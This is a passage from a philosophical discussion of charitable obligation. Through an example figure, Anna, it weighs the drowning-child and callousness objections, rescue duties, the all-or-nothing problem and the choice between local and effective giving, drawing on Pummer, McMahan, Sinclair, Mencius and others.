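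Anna herself fares worst under these weights. If she took $6,000 out of her pension savings for her brother, she would lose about 0.7 units and he would gain about forty times as much. With a multiplier of ten for herself and three for him, she may prefer her own good to his by only a little over three to one. So if she had already given her spare money to strangers, she would have to pay for him out of the pension. The multiplier of ten also requires her to give strangers the remaining $18,000 of her pension savings, which would leave her with only the $36,000 she lives on.

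If the multiplier were 100 instead of ten, she could keep the pension money, and paying for her brother would not reduce the $5,500 she owes strangers.

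## Deciding whether to stop for someone in need nearby

Anna has saved up two years of donations and withdrawn $11,000 in cash to take to a malaria charity. By GiveWell's estimate, the money will prevent two deaths. On the way she sees a child drowning in a pond. Nobody else is near, and going in would ruin the cash in her coat. If distance doesn't change what she owes people, she seems to be choosing between saving one stranger and saving two, so she ought to walk on.

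Hardly anyone believes that we should leave a nearby child to drown so that we can do more good elsewhere. In Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer's *Effective Altruism*, Amy Berg describes the callousness objection as the claim that it can be callous to do the most good when there is an obvious need nearby. This is awkward for Singer, who uses the example of a drowning child to persuade people to donate but appears committed to leaving one in the water. Berg suggests that the objection matters only if giving is a duty. People who thought of their donations as a project they had chosen, like learning the cello, could set it aside to save the child without any conflict.

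The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wrote a speech about a similar case for a debate in St Andrews, and credits it to his "evil twin" because he rejects its conclusion. In the speech, reprinted in *Opposite Day* (Chappell 2016), you are carrying £4,000, enough to save two lives, when you come across a drowning child. The speaker imagines a neighbour who would let the child drown and donate the money. This neighbour means well but seems "robotic", more moved by arithmetic than by sympathy.

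One reader replied that the case is hard to take at face value, because you could take the money out of your pocket first, have the damaged notes replaced, or ask people online to make up the loss. Chappell answered by adding a fire imp who guards the pond and won't let you through until you give him £4,000 to burn. Most people still think you should save the child.

If the doubts about aid lead Anna to halve GiveWell's estimate of how many deaths a donation averts, her $11,000 would avert only one death and the difficulty disappears. It returns if she is carrying $22,000, which would avert two.

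### Mogensen's attempt to keep both judgments

*Should you let one drown to save a greater number through donations?*, a talk abstract by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, starts from what he calls the Equivalence Principle, that our obligations to save distant strangers by donating are no less stringent than our obligation to save the child in the pond. It describes several ways someone who likes this principle might answer the objection.

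One response is to accept that Anna should walk on and dismiss the feeling that she should stop. This is consistent but hard for Singer's side to defend, because the judgment that Anna must save this child is about as secure as the one the argument starts from.

Another answer is that walking on would be right, but only someone with a defective character could do it, and our horror is a response to that character. There is some truth in this, since we do recoil from the robotic neighbour and would still distrust him even if we agreed with his calculations. But most people also think Anna must go in, and a theory about her character doesn't explain why.

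Mogensen rejects both answers. In his chapter *The callousness objection* (2019), he tries to show that the duty to donate is as strong as the duty at the pond and also that Anna mustn't let the child drown. As Greaves and Pummer (2019) explain in their introduction to *Effective Altruism*, he uses a distinction that Derek Parfit noted between two senses in which an obligation can be strong. In the cost-requiring sense, a strong obligation is one you must fulfil even if it requires a great sacrifice. In the conflict-of-duty sense, it is one that takes priority when you can't fulfil two obligations at once.

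One duty can require more sacrifice than another and still give way when the two conflict. Suppose Anna owes a builder $11,000 for work on her roof. She must pay, even if it empties her savings. Many people think she needn't empty her savings to save a stranger's life. But if a stranger would die today without the money, and the builder could wait a month, she may certainly help the stranger and pay the builder late. For people who share these judgments, the duty to pay the debt requires more sacrifice than the duty to save the stranger, but it is weaker when she can't do both on time.

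Mogensen can therefore say that Anna must give up as much to buy nets as to save a child from a pond, but that the child in the pond comes first when she can't do both. Singer's conclusion about her clothes and phone would stand, and nobody would have to walk past a drowning child.

We still need a reason why the child comes first. Mogensen looks for one in a theory about identified and statistical lives. Such theories often compare what each person has at stake. The child in the pond will almost certainly die without Anna, whereas her $11,000 would buy roughly 2,600 nets, each of which makes a child slightly less likely to die, so none of those children has a claim nearly as strong as the drowning child's.

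This is less convincing when we know that people will die. In the poisoned bottles case, each drinker's risk was only one in a thousand. Under a theory that compares risks, Anna should save the drowning child even if her $11,000 would buy the antidote for 2,000 drinkers, two of whom had certainly swallowed poison. It is hard to see why those two should be left to die because nobody can identify them.

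### Whether rescue is a separate duty

Other philosophers instead conclude from the same case that there is a duty of rescue, distinct from the general duty of beneficence and stronger than it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, stopping to save the child means missing the chance to make a donation that would help more. If saving the child were just one more way of helping people, it would be wrong to stop, but many people think it would be wrong not to.

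Defenders of a separate duty explain it in different ways. Fiona Woollard connects it with being personally involved in an emergency, as Anna is once she comes across the child and nobody else can help. Violetta Igneski emphasises how little choice the situation leaves. At the pond, Anna must help a particular person in a particular way immediately, whereas she can usually choose when to act on her duty to fight malaria and whether to provide nets, medicine or something else. Richard Miller proposes a principle of nearby rescue: roughly, if you meet someone close by who is in immediate danger of losing life or limb, you must help when you can do so without a grave loss. He combines it with a looser duty to people in need generally, which does not require you to give so much that you risk making your own life significantly worse.

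One of Chappell's readers suggested a useful test for these explanations. Bob sees a child drowning in a pond in front of him. A thousand kilometres away, a psychopath has tied up two other children beside a bomb, and Bob can stop the bomb only by running to a switch 500 metres from the pond. He doesn't have time to do both. The reader thinks Bob has no obligation to save the child in front of him, and Chappell agrees that the case counts against the speech.

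Chappell imagines his evil twin replying that the switch brings Bob causally close to the distant children, but he doubts that this idea is principled. Miller could perhaps say something similar, since the switch is a means of rescue close at hand. Igneski explains the case more easily. The two distant children need a particular thing from Bob immediately, just as the nearer child does, so he faces two rescues and may choose the larger one. If that is right, the duty of rescue depends much more on immediate danger to particular people than on being near them.

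These philosophers tend to conclude that the pond case shows little about donating, since our certainty about it comes from a duty that donors don't have. Even if they are right that saving the child takes priority over donating nets, Mogensen's distinction is a reason to hesitate before drawing that conclusion. The duty to donate could give way to the duty of rescue whenever the two conflict and still require the same sacrifice when there is nobody to rescue, which is nearly always. But the distinction shows only that this is possible. Someone who wants to show that Anna must give up as much for a donation as for a rescue still has to argue that none of the differences between the two cases matters.

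Theron Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* gives a less comfortable answer, that only cost to you, your autonomy (your freedom to decide how to use what is yours) and special ties can make it permissible to save fewer people when you could save more. The University of St Andrews' summary of the book also bases our permission to pursue our own plans on cost and autonomy. Anna was going to part with the money anyway, so losing it in the pond costs her nothing she meant to keep, and the loss falls on the two strangers. The child isn't a relative or a friend, so she has no special tie to the child either.

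Anna could still say that she would be haunted for years by having watched a child drown, which is a real burden, or that it is up to her whom she helps with her own money. These considerations could make it permissible for her to stop, but they couldn't make it wrong to walk on, and most people think it would be wrong. Igneski, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, writes that Pummer's explanations have limited value for readers who don't share his intuitions, and many readers won't share them in this case.

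One compromise is to give extra weight to someone who needs immediate rescue, but only when weighing that person's needs against other people's. For Anna to save the child instead of buying the nets, the weight must be more than two, but it can't be unlimited. The same reader imagined a switch that would prevent a nuclear explosion in Berlin, and Chappell agrees that a catastrophe on that scale overrides the normal rules.

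A weight of three would also solve the problem with Anna's brother. When his good counted five times as much as a stranger's, his rehabilitation took priority over saving a child in the pond. Tripling the child's 116 units would give 348 against his 150, so Anna must go in to save the child.

### The child at the well and the ox

The Chinese philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, described the feeling that makes it so hard to walk past someone in need. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. They wouldn't feel this to please the child's parents or win their neighbours' praise, or because they disliked the sound of crying. Mencius thought this feeling was the beginning of humaneness, and that people have to cultivate it.

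Mencius also tells a story about King Xuan of Qi. The king saw a man leading an ox to slaughter so that its blood could consecrate a bell. He couldn't bear the animal's frightened look and ordered the man to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was stingy, but Mencius told him the real reason was that he had seen the ox but not the sheep.

The exchange did nothing for the sheep, yet Mencius didn't scold the king. He said that a gentleman who has seen animals alive can't bear to see them die, and so keeps away from the kitchen. But he also told the king that a ruler whose kindness reaches an ox is able to care for his people, and that if they are suffering, it is because he hasn't tried. Scholars disagree about whether Mencius was accusing the king of inconsistency or encouraging him to use an ability he already had.

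The king correctly sensed that the ox was terrified, but this gave him no information about the sheep. Similarly, Anna sees correctly how terrible it would be for the child in the pond to die. She would be making a mistake only if she took her weaker feelings about deaths from malaria as evidence that those deaths matter less.

Chappell suspects that the pull of visible need distorts our comparisons. He suggests imagining a "God's eye view" in which you see the distant people as vividly as the child. He thinks this would be much like finding a second pond just beyond the first with ten children drowning in it, where you should leave the one to save the ten. The reader who proposed the bomb disagreed, saying that even if a camera showed him the children who needed malaria drugs, he thought he would still feel that he had to save the one in the pond. He admitted, though, that he couldn't really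 believe rescuing the child would harm them.

Neither man's reaction is strong evidence, and ten children are many more than two. The bomb case is better evidence, because Bob leaves a child he can see to save two he can't. If seeing were the whole explanation, people should find that almost as callous as leaving the child to buy nets. Most of us don't, so sight probably accounts for only part of the pull at the pond.

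Chappell has also defended the disposition that the speech makes so unattractive. In "Overriding Virtue", which Greaves and Pummer summarise, he calls it abstract benevolence, which means letting the greater good override your natural inclination to help the people whose needs move you most. He considers it an important virtue for imperfect people today. Perhaps perfectly virtuous people wouldn't need it, because distant suffering would already move them enough.

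This is persuasive when Anna is deciding which letters from charities to answer, but riskier at the pond. A person who gets used to overriding pity can also do it for bad reasons, and "I was going to save two others" is convenient to believe for someone who doesn't want to get into cold water. Anna would have to be very sure that she would send the money before relying on this reasoning.

### The cabin on the river

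On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tests whether coming into contact with a problem makes you responsible for it. He imagines a cabin beside a river that carries a drowning child past every hour. In one version, your house burns down and you have to live in the cabin for a few months. You save one child a day and ignore the rest. Five years after you move home, you see a child drowning in the local river. You are late for an important meeting and wearing a nice suit, and this rescue would require ten times the sacrifice of any at the cabin.

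Alexander thinks most people would excuse you for ignoring the thirty-seventh child at the cabin but not for ignoring the one at home. If contact created responsibility, the two refusals would be equally bad, because you are equally in contact with both children. He suggests that we are responding to the rewards of rescuing. The first rescue makes you a hero, so someone who refuses even that must have no moral sense at all, but the thirty-seventh brings little glory.

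Alexander prefers this to the simpler explanation that constant rescues would ruin your life. He says it would seem harsh to demand thirty-seven rescues even if they took only a few hours a day and left you time for everything you needed to do. And we don't let parents abandon their children even when parenthood is ruining their lives. His explanation may be right about whom we blame, but someone who used it to choose whom to save would be seeking admiration, as he says himself.

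In another version of the drowning-child case, you live in the suburbs, and a planned dam will send a river through your garden, where children will drown. A lobbyist owes you one favour. She can either have the river diverted to a place where just as many children will drown, or get the city to hire a part-time lifeguard who will save half of them. If contact is what matters, you have a strong reason to choose the diversion, even though it saves nobody, much as the king in the *Mencius* spared an ox he had seen by having a sheep sacrificed instead.

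Whom we come into contact with in ordinary life is just as arbitrary. Alexander compares Alice, who lives in a rich American town, with Bob, who lives in Zimbabwe. Both earn $200,000 a year, but Bob's housekeeper and school friends are dying of diseases that would be cheap to cure. Bob pays for his closest friend's treatment and lets several others die. Alice meets nobody in need and helps nobody. In Bob's place, she would have done even less, so few people would call her the better person. Contact with people in need gives Bob more chances to fail and reveals a good deal about his character, but Alice's lack of contact is a poor reason to think she owes nothing.

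On Alexander's own account, people who didn't know who they were going to be would agree to rescue those nearby and to set up the common fund for people in desperate need. Ideally the fund would pay rescuers for their trouble, but the rescue rule exists even though the fund doesn't. You would expect a stranger to save your child, so if you leave a stranger's child to drown, you are free-riding on everyone who keeps the rule.

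This reason no longer applies at the cabin. The bargain was never meant to require hundreds of rescues from one person, and nobody else is doing as much, so you betray no one by refusing. Alexander concludes that your obligations there are limited, and no greater than if you lived somewhere else. That seems right about the hundredth child but is much harder to accept about the first, since it would mean that someone could sit on the porch and watch every child go by without doing anything wrong. Perhaps the bargain is one source of the duty to rescue, and the child's need is another.

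The bargain also only partly supports Anna's stopping at the pond. People who didn't know which child they would be would vote for the nets, because they would be twice as likely to be one of the two with malaria. A better argument for stopping is that they would be choosing a rule for real people to follow. Rescuers who pause to compare lives will sometimes get the comparison wrong, sometimes deceive themselves, and often arrive too late, while a rescue almost never results in two other deaths. So they might well agree on a simple rule to go in.

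### What is lost by walking past

It is sometimes right to leave someone in need. If Bob runs to the switch and the child in the pond drowns, he has done nothing wrong, but he should still feel that something bad has happened. *The Separateness of Persons* (2012), a post on Chappell's blog, uses the example of Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two victims, to explain why. She sees that total welfare will be the same either way and is completely indifferent to which of them she saves. The post argues that we can compare values without treating them as interchangeable, so a greater gain to one person can outweigh another's loss but doesn't cancel it.

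The child Bob leaves therefore still has a claim on him, even though something more urgent overrides it. He should shout for help as he runs. If he gets back in time, he should go in, and if he doesn't, he might owe the parents an honest account of what happened. He should feel regret but not guilt, which would imply that he should have chosen otherwise. If he felt only satisfaction at having saved two children, he would be overlooking the third child's claim.

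Calculating before helping would also weaken trust. People can live among strangers partly because they assume that someone will help if they collapse. If we knew that passers-by would first work out whether their time could do more good elsewhere, we would all be less safe and much less at ease. Consequentialists can count this harm, and it gives them a good reason to want people to stop without calculating.

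The same considerations apply when Anna goes into the water. Two people she will never meet may now die, and their deaths would matter just as much as if she had seen their faces. She has reason to regret them too. Hardly anyone in her position would regret them, and this is probably where the pull of visible suffering misleads us most.

### Passing homeless people every day

Rescuing the child costs Anna $11,000 only because the example was set up that way. Calling an ambulance for the man on the pavement takes about ten minutes and deprives no one with malaria of anything, so the callousness objection doesn't arise. If she found someone collapsed every day, the calls would take about sixty hours a year. She would still have to make them, but she would also have good reason to press the town for an outreach team, as the owner of the cabin should press for a lifeguard.

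Most of the people Anna passes haven't collapsed. Suppose eight people ask her for money on her way to work. If she gave each of them $5 on 220 working days, she would spend $8,800 a year, more than the clothes, meals and phone cost combined. Their need is serious, but it differs from the child's in the way Igneski describes, because no single thing she could do this morning would end it. She isn't required to give to all eight every day, any more than the person at the cabin must save every child.

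It isn't always clear whether someone needs emergency help. A man asleep in a doorway may only need to be left alone in July, but in a hard frost he could be dead by morning. If he doesn't respond when a passer-by speaks to him, she should treat it as an emergency. Having called for help on Monday doesn't excuse her from calling again on Tuesday, since he is in as much danger and calling takes as little effort as before.

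Anna may refuse to give money, but she still owes these people an acknowledgment. Looking at someone and saying no takes seconds, and people who sleep on the street often describe being ignored as one of the worst parts of it. She could also decide in advance what she will give and to whom, so that she isn't choosing each morning according to who looks most pitiful or whether she is in a good mood.

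She could also take another route to work. She would feel better, and if she never gave the eight people anything, they would lose little by her avoiding them. But she knows some of them from the shelter, and she might be the person who notices when one of them falls ill.

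## Choosing between a local cause and a distant one

Anna's friendships at the shelter also affect where she wants to send her money. Suppose she has made every gift that morality requires of her and still has $6,000 she could spend on a holiday. She decides to give it away instead, and thinks first of the shelter. With the money, the malaria charity would avert about one death, or half a death if she halves GiveWell's estimate. The shelter would keep a few people warm for some weeks.

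Most people would say the choice is up to her. If she may spend the $6,000 on herself, it seems strange that she could do wrong by spending it on homeless people. But this assumes that anyone who is free to do no good is also free to do as little good as they like. Derek Parfit gave a counterexample in 1982. Suppose you can save one or both of a stranger's arms, at the same great sacrifice to yourself either way. You may refuse to save either, but if you make the sacrifice, it is wrong to save only one.

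A similar puzzle arises about wages. A company is free not to open a factory in a poor country. If it opens one and pays very little, workers may still gain, yet many people think such wages are wrong. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz offers one explanation for both this case and giving to a wasteful charity, which can also seem wrong even though doing nothing is permissible and giving is better.

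### The all or nothing problem

In 2017 Joe Horton showed that judgments like Parfit's lead to a problem. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, or you can let the building crush your arms and save either one child or both. It is permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice. But saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice.

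Suppose you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both. Of the two remaining options, saving neither is permitted and saving only one is wrong. So it seems you ought to let both children die, which is absurd. Anna's case has the same structure. If giving to the shelter is wrong, keeping the money is permitted, and she isn't going to give to the malaria charity, it seems she ought to keep the money and take the holiday.

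Horton's own answer is that your willingness to lose your arms removes your excuse for not saving both children. If you weren't willing to save either, it would be permissible to do nothing, but since you are willing to save one, you must save both. If you still won't, you should do the next best thing and save one.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for this answer. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view they were required to. The soldier who throws himself on the grenade would only be doing his duty. Second, the answer is unfair because it requires less of people who are more selfish. Suppose you and a neighbour each face the choice about the children, and you both keep your arms. You were torn and would willingly have given them up, while your neighbour never considered it.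 Horton's view implies that you did wrong and your neighbour didn't.

Pummer thinks the mistake is to infer from "this is wrong and that is permitted" that "if you won't do the best thing, you should do the permitted one". The inference often works. If you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing, because saying something nasty would be wrong. But suppose you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that also drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. A second button does the same and also saves another child from losing a foot. You aren't required to press either. Pressing the first seems wrong, since you would let a child lose a foot for nothing. If the inference were valid, anyone who wasn't going to press the second button ought to press neither and let a hundred children die.

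He replaces it with what he calls a conditional permission. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. With three children, you ought to save all three or none, but if you aren't going to save all three, you ought to save two or none, and so on.

An act can therefore be wrong, given everything you could have done, and still be permitted on the assumption that you won't do the best thing. We accept that a man determined to kill someone ought at least to do it painlessly, though this doesn't make painless murder acceptable. In the same way, deciding not to save one child doesn't make it right to save only the other. The conditional permission only means that, if you won't save both, nobody should tell you to save neither.

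### From the building to the bank transfer

Horton and Pummer both think this applies to charity. Pummer finds it incredible that it could be wrong to sacrifice your arms to save a few nearby strangers when the same sacrifice could have saved many, but fine to give a sum of money that saves a few distant strangers when it could have saved many. On his view, Anna may keep the $6,000, but if she gives it away, she must give it where it helps most, other things being equal. If she isn't going to do that, she may still give it to the shelter.

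The two cases differ because leaving the second child unsaved benefits no one, whereas if Anna gives to the malaria charity, the shelter's guests lose something they would have had. Pummer answers with a version in which you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or five others. Here the one child loses out if you save the five, but Pummer still thinks it wrong to save the one. He concedes that this is less obvious than in the original case.

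He argues that the choice would be wrong if neither rescue required a sacrifice, and that an equal sacrifice on both sides shouldn't change that. Pummer's blog post for Oxford University Press, *The moral mathematics of letting people die*, gives an example without any sacrifice. You are on a pier with one life raft. You can push it to the left and save one stranger, or to the right and save two. The claim of one person on the right balances the claim of the person on the left, but nothing balances the claim of the other person on the right. Someone who pushes the raft to the left because they just want to help somebody, no matter how many, has done wrong.

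Jeff McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, sympathises with effective altruism but doubts that this reasoning applies to ordinary gifts. His main example is the American hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who left an estate worth between $3 billion and $8 billion. Her dog got $12 million, which the trustees later cut to $2 million. Most of the rest went to a charitable trust with the care of dogs as its first purpose. The trust's mission had included medical care for poor people, especially children, until she deleted that clause.

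McMahan thinks most of the money wasn't morally hers, even if it was legally hers, and that this part should have gone where it would do the most good. But he assumes she was entitled to burn some of it, and he asks whether giving that part to dogs could still be wrong. The same question applies to Anna's $6,000, on a smaller scale.

McMahan approaches the question through a case of Kagan's. Someone enters a burning building at great risk and finds a child and a caged bird. She can carry out only one, and she takes the bird. Nearly everyone thinks this is wrong, even though she was free to stay outside. McMahan explains that she has already run the risk by the time she chooses. Saving the child now requires no significant further sacrifice, so she must do it, and her fondness for birds doesn't excuse her failure to. She would have the same duty if someone had thrown her into the building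 against her will.

McMahan then changes the case so that the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, with no time to use both. Now the rescuer has to choose between them before she takes the risk, so she never has the option of saving the child at no further risk. If she was free to stay outside, it is hard to explain why she may not go in for the bird. McMahan thinks most giving is like this. Anna loses the $6,000 only when she gives it, and by then she has already chosen where it goes.

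The timing can't matter as much as McMahan's argument requires. If Anna first puts the $6,000 into a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities, she has already made the sacrifice. On McMahan's reasoning, she must then send the money to the malaria charity unless passing over the shelter would itself be a serious loss to her. If she had written a cheque instead, she could have chosen the shelter on a whim. It is hard to believe that her duty depends on whether she uses a fund or a cheque. The two entrances also look less important if there is one child behind the first and five behind the second. Someone who ran in for the one child, with no reason to prefer that child, would find it hard to justify the choice to the parents of the five.

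McMahan is also uneasy about his conclusion. He admits that letting someone go in to save the bird seems counterintuitive, and he notices that the same reasoning would apply to harm. If two ways of rescuing someone were equally burdensome to the rescuer, and only one would injure the attacker, his argument seems to allow the rescuer to choose the harmful one.

McMahan also takes up the all or nothing problem with a harsher example. A racist can make a great sacrifice to save a white person, or make the same sacrifice to save both that person and a black person, but he refuses to save a black person. McMahan can't believe that morality requires the white person to die because of the racist's attitudes. He suggests that saving only the white person is wrong but not impermissible, because it ought not to be done, though it is better than saving no one, which is permitted. He isn't confident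 that this is coherent. Pummer's conditional permission also handles the case, and it doesn't need a category of acts that are wrong but not impermissible. It lets us say that the racist does wrong without wishing he had saved no one.

### Sinclair's reply

In *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Sinclair rejects the inference from rescue to charity altogether, arguing that it relies on a half-hearted rejection of consequentialism. Roughly, the half-hearted view is that we would have to do the most good if we lost nothing by it, and that our own losses then excuse us. A thorough non-consequentialist starts instead with what particular people can claim from us. The second child under the building has a claim to your help, and you can no longer cite the loss of your arms as a reason to refuse it. But if nobody has a claim to Anna's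 $6,000, she wrongs nobody by giving it to the shelter.

This leaves open why the child would have such a claim when people at risk of malaria don't. Sinclair has since proposed an answer in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*. He accepts that distance, vividness and the presence of other helpers don't matter in themselves, but thinks they matter as signs that someone has engaged with another person's plight. If you engage with it and still don't help, we can presume that you care less about that person than you are required to.

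Sinclair gives the example of George, who dials a wrong number in New York and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts. Roman collapses during the call. George must phone an ambulance, even though Roman is far away and George can't see him. Sinclair compares this with a cyclist who passes a school with a faulty gate and doesn't notice a five-year-old who has slipped out and is about to fall into a river. The cyclist is close and could have saved the child, but hasn't done the kind of wrong that someone does by watching a child drown, even if the cyclist has spent years warning the authorities that a child would die there. Sinclair thinks our knowledge of global poverty is like the cyclist's knowledge of the gate, since we know that people are dying but usually aren't responding to any particular one of them.

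On this view, Anna has engaged with the shelter's guests and not with the children in Nigeria, so giving to the shelter instead of to them isn't like leaving a child to drown in a pond. This view could let people avoid duties by taking care not to learn about anyone. Sinclair accepts that failing to engage can itself be wrong, as when a parent doesn't check on a young child in the bath. But he says this is because we expect parents to pay attention, and that we would need a further argument to show that we owe strangers the same attention.

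He is right that Pummer's cases don't supply that argument. They describe someone who knows exactly what is happening to a particular person, and few donors are in that position. But Anna isn't much like the cyclist either. She has read GiveWell's estimates and compared what the two gifts would do. If she gives to the shelter because she likes its logo, we could fairly say that she didn't take the deaths seriously. She needs a better reason than that, even if her choice isn't as bad as leaving a child in a pond.

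### What donors do

Most donors don't compare causes in this way. Giving USA, an annual report on American charity, estimated total giving in 2024 at about $590 billion, of which roughly 6% went to international affairs. Religious organisations received about four times as much, and they spend some of it on work abroad, so the international share is probably a little higher than 6%.

These figures don't prove that people care more about local needs, because churches pass round a collection plate every week and a shelter can ask its neighbours in person, while the families who need nets can't ask anyone in Anna's town. But experiments suggest that preference is part of the reason. In hypothetical choices, Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska (2011) found a tendency to favour people in one's own country. Jonathan Berman and colleagues (2018) gave participants figures that made it easy to compare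 charities' effectiveness, but participants still often chose a less effective charity when they preferred its cause. They paid more attention to the figures when choosing investments or allocating aid on behalf of an organisation.

People apparently see their own giving as a way to express what they care about, and an organisation's giving as a job to do well. This explains why Anna's neighbours would be surprised to hear her choice criticised, but it doesn't show that they are right. The people who gain or lose by a gift have just as much at stake whether the money is Anna's or a foundation's.

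### Reasons that could justify the shelter

Anna might say that she would otherwise spend the money on a holiday, so the malaria charity loses nothing. This is a good reason for the shelter to accept her cheque and for her friends not to talk her out of giving it. But it can't justify her choice, because only her own decision stops her from giving to the malaria charity. The rescuer who dislikes one of the children could likewise say that they would never have saved that child anyway, and this wouldn't justify their choice either.

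Better knowledge can justify giving to the shelter if it shows that the gift would do more good. Suppose Anna has a key to the building and knows that the boiler is failing. Without $6,000 for a new one, the shelter will close for two weeks of hard frost, and she reasonably thinks there is an even chance that someone will die as a result. The gift would then avert about half a death, as much as her cautious estimate for nets. She would still have to check that the town council or another donor wouldn't pay for the boiler anyway. Being able to see what her money has bought explains why giving locally is satisfying, but it doesn't justify the gift in the same way, because it doesn't make the guests better off.

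Living in the town gives her a different kind of reason to give locally. She benefits from the hospitals, parks and volunteers that her neighbours support, so it would be unfair to contribute nothing. But she owes only her fair share. If the shelter needs $200,000 a year and 2,000 households could afford to help, her share is $100, and her shifts have probably been worth many times that. If the shelter had once taken her in, she would owe it more out of gratitude, as she would owe a brother who had paid her rent, though even gratitude has some limit.

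A promise can settle which cause to support. If Anna told the shelter in March that she would pay for the boiler, and the manager has signed a contract, she must pay, even if she has since read about a malaria charity. Her promise gives the shelter a claim to this money that the charity doesn't have. But she needed a reason to make the promise, and she can't avoid comparing the causes by rushing to promise the money to the one she already prefers.

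That leaves her history with the shelter, the reason most donors would give. According to Sinclair, the special ties that Pummer accepts as a reason to do less good include ties to causes as well as to people. In McMahan's view, someone who gives to research on the disease that killed her father would lose something beyond the money if she gave elsewhere. If he is right, we can ask how large that loss must be to justify doing less good.

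Both gifts would cost Anna $6,000, so losing the money can't be her reason to prefer the shelter. Whether she may choose it depends on how much worse off she would be if the shelter went without her gift. Suppose the money would do 63 units of good if spent on nets and three if given to the shelter. If she has made the eight gifts in the invented schedule used earlier, her multiplier is about 300, so she may choose the shelter if passing it over would leave her at least 0.2 units worse off (the 60-unit difference divided by 300). That is about what she would lose by going without new clothes, meals out and a new phone for a year.

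She might well lose that much if the shelter were about to close, since most of her friends are there. But if the money would pay for new carpets, she would be a little disappointed not to get them, and not for long. The same calculation would count against many gifts to universities and museums, since donors are often fond of the place but would lose little if somebody else paid for the new wing.

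Her friendships with the guests also give their needs some extra weight, but not enough to make the gift a duty. If she gives their needs a weight of three, as seemed reasonable for her brother's, the shelter's three units count as nine.

Anna's history with the shelter may justify only part of the gift. If she gave the shelter $1,000 and kept working her shifts, she would still be a loyal supporter, and it would be harder to say what she lost by sending the other $5,000 to the malaria charity. Some donors already divide their gifts this way, and the psychologists Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene (2023) found that many people choosing between a favourite charity and a highly effective one liked the option of splitting their money. A strict reading of Pummer's view still counts against giving the shelter $1,000, unless Anna's connection to it justifies the gift. But the main conclusion of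 *The Rules of Rescue* is that many people must, over their whole lives, provide at least as much help as they would have as effective altruists. Anna could meet that standard and still pay for some of the shelter's beds, if she had already sent enough to the malaria charity.

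## Finding a middle position and testing it

Anna now has the outline of a plan. Each year she would send several thousand dollars to the malaria charity and a little to the shelter. This year she would also pay for her brother's rehabilitation, and she would put the rest into her pension. Most people would find this sensible, but she might have settled on it only because she dislikes both extremes, which wouldn't make it right.

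Mencius described Yang Zhu as a man who wouldn't pluck out one hair to benefit the world, and Mozi, who taught universal love, as someone who would wear himself bald and footsore to do so. Zimo, a contemporary of Mencius, held to the middle. Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, notes that scholars still disagree about who Zimo was. Mencius thought Zimo came close to the truth but criticised him, arguing that someone who insists on the middle without weighing the circumstances is no better than someone who holds to an extreme, because both seize on one part of the right way to live and throw away the rest.

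Splitting the difference between two views is a mistake because the midpoint depends on which views are considered. Suppose Narveson tells Anna that she may keep all $24,000, someone else tells her to give it all away, and she settles on $12,000. Then a third person says she should also move somewhere cheaper and give $40,000. The midpoint is now $20,000, so she owes another $8,000, although nothing has changed for her or for any child with malaria. A midpoint also depends on describing the extremes fairly. Andreini points out that other early sources don't portray Yang Zhu as radically selfish. One of them says he wanted to preserve what was genuine in himself and not let outside things entangle him, which is much closer to Anna's own view.

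Mencius gave an example of weighing a rule against a person's need. The courtier Chunyu Kun asked him whether ritual forbids men and women to touch, and then whether he would give his hand to a drowning sister-in-law. Mencius said that only a wild beast would refuse. The rule against touching is still a good one, but her life matters more. Chunyu Kun then asked why Mencius didn't hold out his hand to the whole world, which was drowning too. Mencius replied that the world is saved by the right way of governing, not by hand.

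A principled middle position therefore has to justify the limit it sets. Anna should also be able to use that justification to work out how much more or less she owes when the facts change. Philosophers have proposed at least six such positions, and each handles some cases badly.

### Kant's latitude

Immanuel Kant distinguished duties that specify exactly what you must do, such as repaying a debt, from duties to adopt a goal. He argued that everyone must make other people's happiness a goal. Everybody sometimes needs help, so nobody can consistently want a world in which people never help each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of duty leaves you some choice about when and how much to help, as long as you do a reasonable amount over time. Anna could spend this year's money on cello lessons and give more next year.

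Kant's readers disagree about what limits the duty to help others. According to *About the Groundwork*, the limit is our own happiness, which we needn't sacrifice to make others happy. Vogt thinks it is our duty to develop our own abilities, so the cello lessons could limit what Anna owes to strangers even if she hated practising. This gives her a better excuse than pleasure would, but a rich person with many talents to develop could use the same excuse to give strangers much less.

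Latitude alone also seems to let Anna refuse help that she could give without any sacrifice. Slater (2021), in *Miller's Tale*, quotes Alice Pinheiro Walla, who answers, much as Noggle does, that refusing sometimes amounts to abandoning the commitment to help. But the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that if refusing shows a lack of commitment only when helping requires little sacrifice, then the sacrifice excuses Anna in the other cases. She would then need a way to compare her sacrifice with other people's gain, and Kant doesn't supply one.

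### Doing enough good

Another proposal, satisficing consequentialism, requires us to produce only enough good, rather than as much as possible. Its best-known defender, Michael Slote, observed that sensible people often settle for enough in their own affairs, as when someone sells a house for a good price without holding out for the highest one.

An outcome might be good enough because everyone in it already lives reasonably well, or because you have achieved a reasonable share of the improvement you could have made. Not everyone in Anna's world lives reasonably well, so she has to use the second standard. If a reasonable share is two thirds, and the most good she could do is spend all $24,000 on nets, she must give $16,000.

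This rule is too lenient in some cases and too demanding in others because it ignores how much you must sacrifice. If one button would save four people and another would save six, and pressing either requires no sacrifice, the rule lets you press the first. Yet if you could save six people by giving up your life, the rule might excuse you from saving all six and still require you to die for four of them. The two-thirds threshold is also hard to defend, since nothing in the idea of "enough" favours it over a half or nine tenths.

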